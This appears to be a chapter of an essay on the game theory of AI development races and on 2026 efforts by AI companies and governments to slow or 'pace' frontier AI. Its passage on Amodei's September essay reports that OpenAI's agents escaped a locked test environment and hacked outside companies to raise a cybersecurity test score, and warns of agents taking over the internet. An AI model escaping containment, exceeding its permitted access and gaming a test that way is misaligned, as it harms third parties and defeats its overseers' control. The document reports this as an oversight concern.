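*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which one country starts ahead. Two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. A country that races accepts a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins, while a country that pauses takes full precautions that remove this risk. The pausing country can still win, though more slowly, so the paper's "moratorium" is closer to a careful race than to a ban. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 0 if the winner takes everything, and everyone loses *C* in a catastrophe.

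They find four possible outcomes. Both countries may race ("preemption"), or both may pause whatever the other does ("safe harmony"). They may be in a stag hunt ("trust"), where either a mutual race or a mutual pause is stable. Or the leader may pause while the laggard races ("subversion"). The ranges below come from putting numbers into their formulas, assuming that the winner takes everything and that there is little uncertainty about what it takes to win. The right-hand column describes a leader who would win 88 percent of the time if both countries behaved alike.

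| Cost of catastrophe (*C*) | Countries level | One country well ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.4 | Both race | Both race |
| 1.4 to 1.6 | Both race | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 1.6 to 3.6 | Both race or both pause | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 3.6 to 8.9 | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
| Above 8.9 | Both pause | Both pause |

A lead lets the country in front be more careful, but it also tempts the country behind to race. If the leader pauses, the country behind can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent by racing. At moderate costs, this temptation rules out a mutual pause that would be stable between equals. At higher costs, the lead makes trust unnecessary, because the country behind can see that the leader will pause regardless and prefers to pause too.

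The 15 percent figure is less certain than the rest of the model. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of AI researchers, including one in which between 38 and 51 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster on this scale. These forecasts concern how AI will turn out overall, rather than how much danger a race adds to a careful project, which is the quantity the model requires.

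Policy researchers at RAND, an American research institute, have reached a similar view of what matters. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which each sabotages the other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play or the option of striking first makes things worse. The result on repetition is a reason not to rely on Sugden's tit-for-tat here. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root includes the accumulating risk of catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues credit another RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, with combining the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt in one model.

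In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) also let the players react to each other over time. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to improve their AI, while safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. Pacing means limiting how fast capabilities improve so that safety research can keep up. Whenever the more capable firm's AI is ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm that has fallen behind races to catch up, which adds no danger because the risk depends only on the more capable system. The leader goes at most a chosen distance past the safe level, then waits.

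When the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium. In the middle range, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and when the danger is high, only pacing is. Faster safety research and more patient firms make pacing easier to sustain. Firms that hide their latest systems make it harder, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

The game is a deadlock in part of the low-danger range because the firms' profits grow when both improve at the same rate. Suppose two firms racing side by side would increase their profits by 4 percent a year, and safety research moves at half their top speed. By Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, the firms would earn more by racing forever than by pacing as long as the effective risk of disaster was below 2 percent a year, which adds up to about 18 percent over a decade. The firms accept risks up to that level because they count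 only their own lost profits. They would pace at lower levels of risk if they also counted the harm to everyone else.

These papers suggest that whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how large the risk is. They also give little support to the idea that a large risk will stop the race by itself, since both racing and restraint are stable over a wide range of risk levels.

### People playing the race

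Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a race game for money. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished. Participants played in pairs, each acting as a company developing a technology. In every round they chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round.

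Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. But a winner who had played Unsafe could lose everything. The chance of this rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. For players who always make the same choice, the expected totals over an average race of nine rounds are:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Both Unsafe | Safe against Unsafe |
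|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 |

Two players who always choose Unsafe get 68(1 − *p*) each, where *p* is now the maximum risk. If *p* is above about 13 percent, this is less than the 59 each would get if both always chose Safe. So the group with a 10 percent risk was in a deadlock, while the other two were in stag hunts. With these totals, a player choosing one strategy for the whole game would need to be 68 percent sure that the other would play Safe for Safe to be the better choice when the maximum risk was 60 percent, but only 3 percent sure when it was 90 percent.

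Despite so large a change, the subjects chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time in both groups, compared with 64 percent in the 10 percent group. Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that higher risk would make people more careful and that a person's general attitude to risk would matter. The data supported neither prediction. One reason may be that players could change their choice every round. A player who plays Unsafe once and then copies a consistently Safe opponent wins by half a step at little risk, so playing Safe every time isn't an equilibrium even at 90 percent.

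The opponent's last move did predict a player's choices. Seeing the other player choose Unsafe roughly doubled the odds of choosing it in the next round. The finding about falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. After a round in which both had played Safe, players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe than players who were ahead. This difference was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another, and it didn't hold for players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves. Fernández Domingos and Han found both patterns while exploring the data rather than by testing a prediction.

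Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models, which chose Unsafe between 17 and 83 percent of the time in the first five rounds. Each model's play was less varied than the human subjects' play. In a separate test, a small model recalled the rules almost perfectly but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time, so a plausible move is poor evidence that a model understands the game.

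### From games to companies and states

The subjects knew the odds and the prizes, but nobody knows *q* or *D* for superintelligence. They also risked only their own money, and a setback hurt only the player who had won, whereas loss of control would hurt both sides and everyone else. The experiment can show that people playing a short game for a few pounds respond to a reckless opponent by being reckless themselves, but not how a board or a cabinet would act if it believed its own survival was at stake.

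A company's payoffs may also differ from those of the people inside it. In a 2023 article in Time, the researcher Katja Grace wrote that whether Meta beats Microsoft may not matter much to most of us, but could matter a great deal to researchers and investors who want fame and fortune. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), she adds that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish player, and that people's eagerness to race doesn't prove the prize is worth having. A country's interests can also differ from those of its leaders. Roussel and colleagues note that an American president faces an election every four years, which can make a short-term lead more attractive than the country's long-term interest.

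Moves in a real race also influence later ones. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race, an effect missing from a game in which players choose only once and at the same time. A government that speeds up because it expects its rival to do so may cause the rival to speed up.

Most of these models have two players, but several companies are competing to build the most capable AI. The Texas students found it much harder to rely on 14 others than on one. If a company needs to be 44 percent sure that all four of its rivals will pause, and they decide independently, it must think each one about 82 percent likely to pause.

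## What it takes to slow AI development together

A company that would slow down only if its rivals did needs a reason to expect they will. It also needs a way to check on them, a legal way to reach an agreement, and protection against anyone who breaks the agreement or never joins it. AI companies worked on all of these in the second half of 2026.

### Declaring a willingness to slow down

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies warned in the statement *Pacing the Frontier* that AI could soon automate AI research and then improve faster than people can understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing this process. More than 1,300 people have signed the statement, according to Fist and Khan's *Should we pace AI self improvement*. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI,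 and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic.

The signatories write that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, called this a classic prisoner's dilemma. But slowing down alone is a losing move in a stag hunt too. The situation is a prisoner's dilemma only if a company would still race after all its rivals had slowed down, and the signatories don't say whether it would.

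John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. If researchers at every company privately wanted a slowdown but assumed their rivals didn't, a public list of names could show them all at once that they were wrong. This helps in a stag hunt, but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where each company does better by racing whatever the others do.

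Most employees don't set their company's pace, so what the chief executives say matters more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident that OpenAI had disclosed in July. Its AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

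Three rivals replied within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote "Dario is right", although he had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace development of the most advanced AI. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, thought the direction was right but the details needed work.

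An alarming incident can raise leaders' estimates of *q*, the risk of losing control. A higher *q* can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and public agreement then gives each leader more reason to expect the others to cooperate.

David Sacks, a former Trump official, wasn't persuaded and dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, it was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favor them. An insincere company would fail this test, but a sincere one might too, because, as in the stag hunt, a company that wants to slow down may be unwilling to do it alone. The test becomes fairer once all the companies have said they will slow down.

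It is less clear what they have agreed to do. Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators confirm it, not that companies halt training. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers in a jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. Dean Ball, a signatory whom Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, wants a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". Companies could all sincerely promise to pace the frontier and then do different things, like callers in Oberlin who remember the same precedent but disagree about who should call back.

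### Checking that rivals comply

An AI company can't easily see how fast a rival is training its next model. Suppose a company would gain 10 a month by secretly breaking an agreement, and lose 60 once its rivals found out and started racing again. It comes out ahead if it can hide the cheating for more than six months. If inspectors would notice within two months, it would gain at most 20 before losing 60. In a stag hunt, no company wants to cheat on a rival who cooperates, so inspectors help instead by showing each company that the others have slowed down.

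Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. They would have offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei considers them the key to verifying any promise about the pace of development, and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to admitting them without waiting for anyone else. Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow.

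Six days later, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had begun receiving employee-like access. The team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

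Embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about it and talk to the people who make them. This should let them check whether a company is keeping a specific promise, such as waiting two weeks before using a new model for research, but only at companies that have let them in.

Outside assessors may also be unable to publish what they learn. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which is close to what a speed limit would have to measure. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

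Evidence that would reassure rivals can therefore also help them race. An evaluator can avoid this by examining the evidence and publishing only a verdict, but then the rivals have to trust the evaluator. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks they shouldn't. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

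That last objection seems to me the harder one to answer.

A bank's supervisors work for a regulator that the bank can't dismiss, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Anthropic notes that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay for them.

### When rivals may not agree

Cooperation isn't always good for people outside the group. If the two prisoners in the prisoner's dilemma are guilty, they do better if both stay silent, but the public does better if both confess. Similarly, companies could all earn more by agreeing to raise prices or to stop improving their products, so antitrust law forbids such agreements to keep them competing.

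On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They hope to represent paying subscribers across the country. They argue that the companies agreed to slow AI development, largely through Amodei's essay and the replies to it on 12 September, and that slower progress makes a subscription less valuable.

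Companies may legally reach the same decision separately, so the legal question is largely whether an essay and three public replies amount to an agreement. The more firmly the companies assure each other that they will slow down, the more their assurances look like an illegal agreement.

The companies did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the suit, but Amodei and Altman had already addressed the legal problem. Amodei had asked the government to mediate, or at least to issue a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. Altman had replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law to begin. Both can be right, because a company can admit evaluators on its own, but the companies have to agree with each other to set a common speed limit.

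Nick Rowley, the plaintiffs' lead attorney, says AI "could kill us all" if "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies control its safety. His suspicion of such agreements has some basis. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and a cartel offers its members a similar benefit. Limiting the pace of development could also keep the leading companies ahead, or come with rules that a new competitor couldn't afford to follow.

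But subscribers would also suffer from a loss of control, and Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that the public might want the companies to go even slower than the companies themselves would choose. This is a good argument for a slowdown, but not for letting the companies set its terms in private. The plaintiffs say they don't object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or any agency for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

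### Promises and penalties

The White House chose a voluntary agreement instead. On 29 September, Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Companies should monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight.

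The accord creates no new legal requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". The accord resembles the Filter Pact before Steve made himself king, except that none of its four layers limits speed, so a company could keep every promise in it and still race.

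In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for a law. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) explains what each would require. Anthropic has taken some related steps voluntarily.

| Principle | What the law would require | Related step by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | Publishes risk reports, some of which METR has reviewed |
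| Testing | Tests by the government or licensed organizations, with a government power to block training or release | Works with outside evaluators, who have no such power |
| Embedded evaluators | Employee-like access at every frontier company | Gives a METR team this access |
| Limit on self-improvement | Possibly a waiting period before a much more capable model may help build its successors | Is trying a 14-day wait |
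| Pacing | Limits on how fast capabilities advance across the industry | Delayed training its next model by at least six weeks |

Amodei writes that nobody should rely on self-regulation, because the "defection of one company" would be enough to endanger the public. The Texas students faced the same problem, since one low choice set the result for the whole group. If each of five companies were 95 percent likely to keep an agreement, and they decided independently, the chance that all five would keep it is about 77 percent. A penalty raises the odds of compliance by making defection less attractive. The power to block a model goes further by removing what a company would gain from defecting.

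Amodei also believes that companies can make safety a competitive advantage. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies then take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". Similarly, if buyers paid each fish farmer an extra $300 a month for using a filter, the farmers would not need a pact or a king to keep the lake clean.

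Amodei admits that a company has more influence of this kind when it leads, and that leading also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to race toward superintelligence as well as toward safety. He considers Anthropic's own standard of safety "still woefully inadequate", so he thinks running both races is a bad trade. He also complains that Amodei asserts without argument that good choices can make the risks very small. Much of their disagreement is about how far careful work can lower *q*.

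They agree that states should be free to pass stricter laws and that AI companies should remain liable for harm they cause. Mowshowitz adds that liability alone isn't enough because the incentives are misaligned. A company can't pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter it from risking a disaster that would cost far more.

### Developers outside the agreement

An American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. That lead may be shrinking, since Axios reports that Chinese open-weight models are catching up. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model, and countries can't recall them through a later agreement.

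If American companies had a three-month lead and worked at half speed while Chinese companies kept going, the lead would last six months. At three-quarters speed, it would last a year. In both cases, slowing down would delay American progress by only three months, whereas Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. The true lead is hard to measure because companies also have models they haven't released. Slower American progress may also slow Chinese progress, to the extent that Chinese developers rely on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one).

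Amodei wants to protect the lead by stopping sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, blocking remote access to data centers, guarding model weights and cracking down on distillation. These measures would allow a longer slowdown at home, but they give Chinese developers no reason to slow down.

Amodei looks to diplomacy, and ranks possible agreements between countries by how hard they would be to reach. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be hardest. The order makes sense, because a country gives up little by observing such a ban, while it could gain a great deal by secretly breaking a speed limit. But Amodei argues that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" sacrifices little strategic advantage, and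 he compares such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but let each country keep its deterrent.

So far, governments have pursued easier measures. In September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline doesn't limit AI development, but it could help in a race where the two sides disagree about *q*, since a pause requires each to believe that the other sees the danger too. On 30 November, British prime minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Britain plans to pursue it in 2027, while it chairs the G20, which includes the United States and China.

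AI Futures Project suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be better than waiting for an international deal. Its earlier plan put the international deal first.

### Whether development has slowed

The clearest evidence of a slowdown is that Anthropic moved the start of its next model's training from November to January, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behavior matches what its developers intend. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. OpenAI had also paused training after its agents' break-ins.

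The 14-day wait is a smaller step. A company that finished a new frontier model every three months would be limited to its previous model for this research about 15 percent of the time.

Individual delays don't show whether the industry as a whole has slowed. The acceleration Amodei described in September came before the chief executives endorsed a slowdown, so it can't show whether they have kept their word.

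Model releases are an imperfect measure of the pace of AI development. A model released in November reflects earlier training decisions, and Anthropic's delay can affect only models released later. Companies can also hold back a finished model while they use it for research, so releases could slow down while development speeds up, or the reverse.

Faster progress also wouldn't prove that the companies had broken their word. If AI is speeding up its own development, a company could move more slowly than it otherwise would have and still move faster than it did last year. Ball and the signatories he knows would be content with that kind of slowdown.
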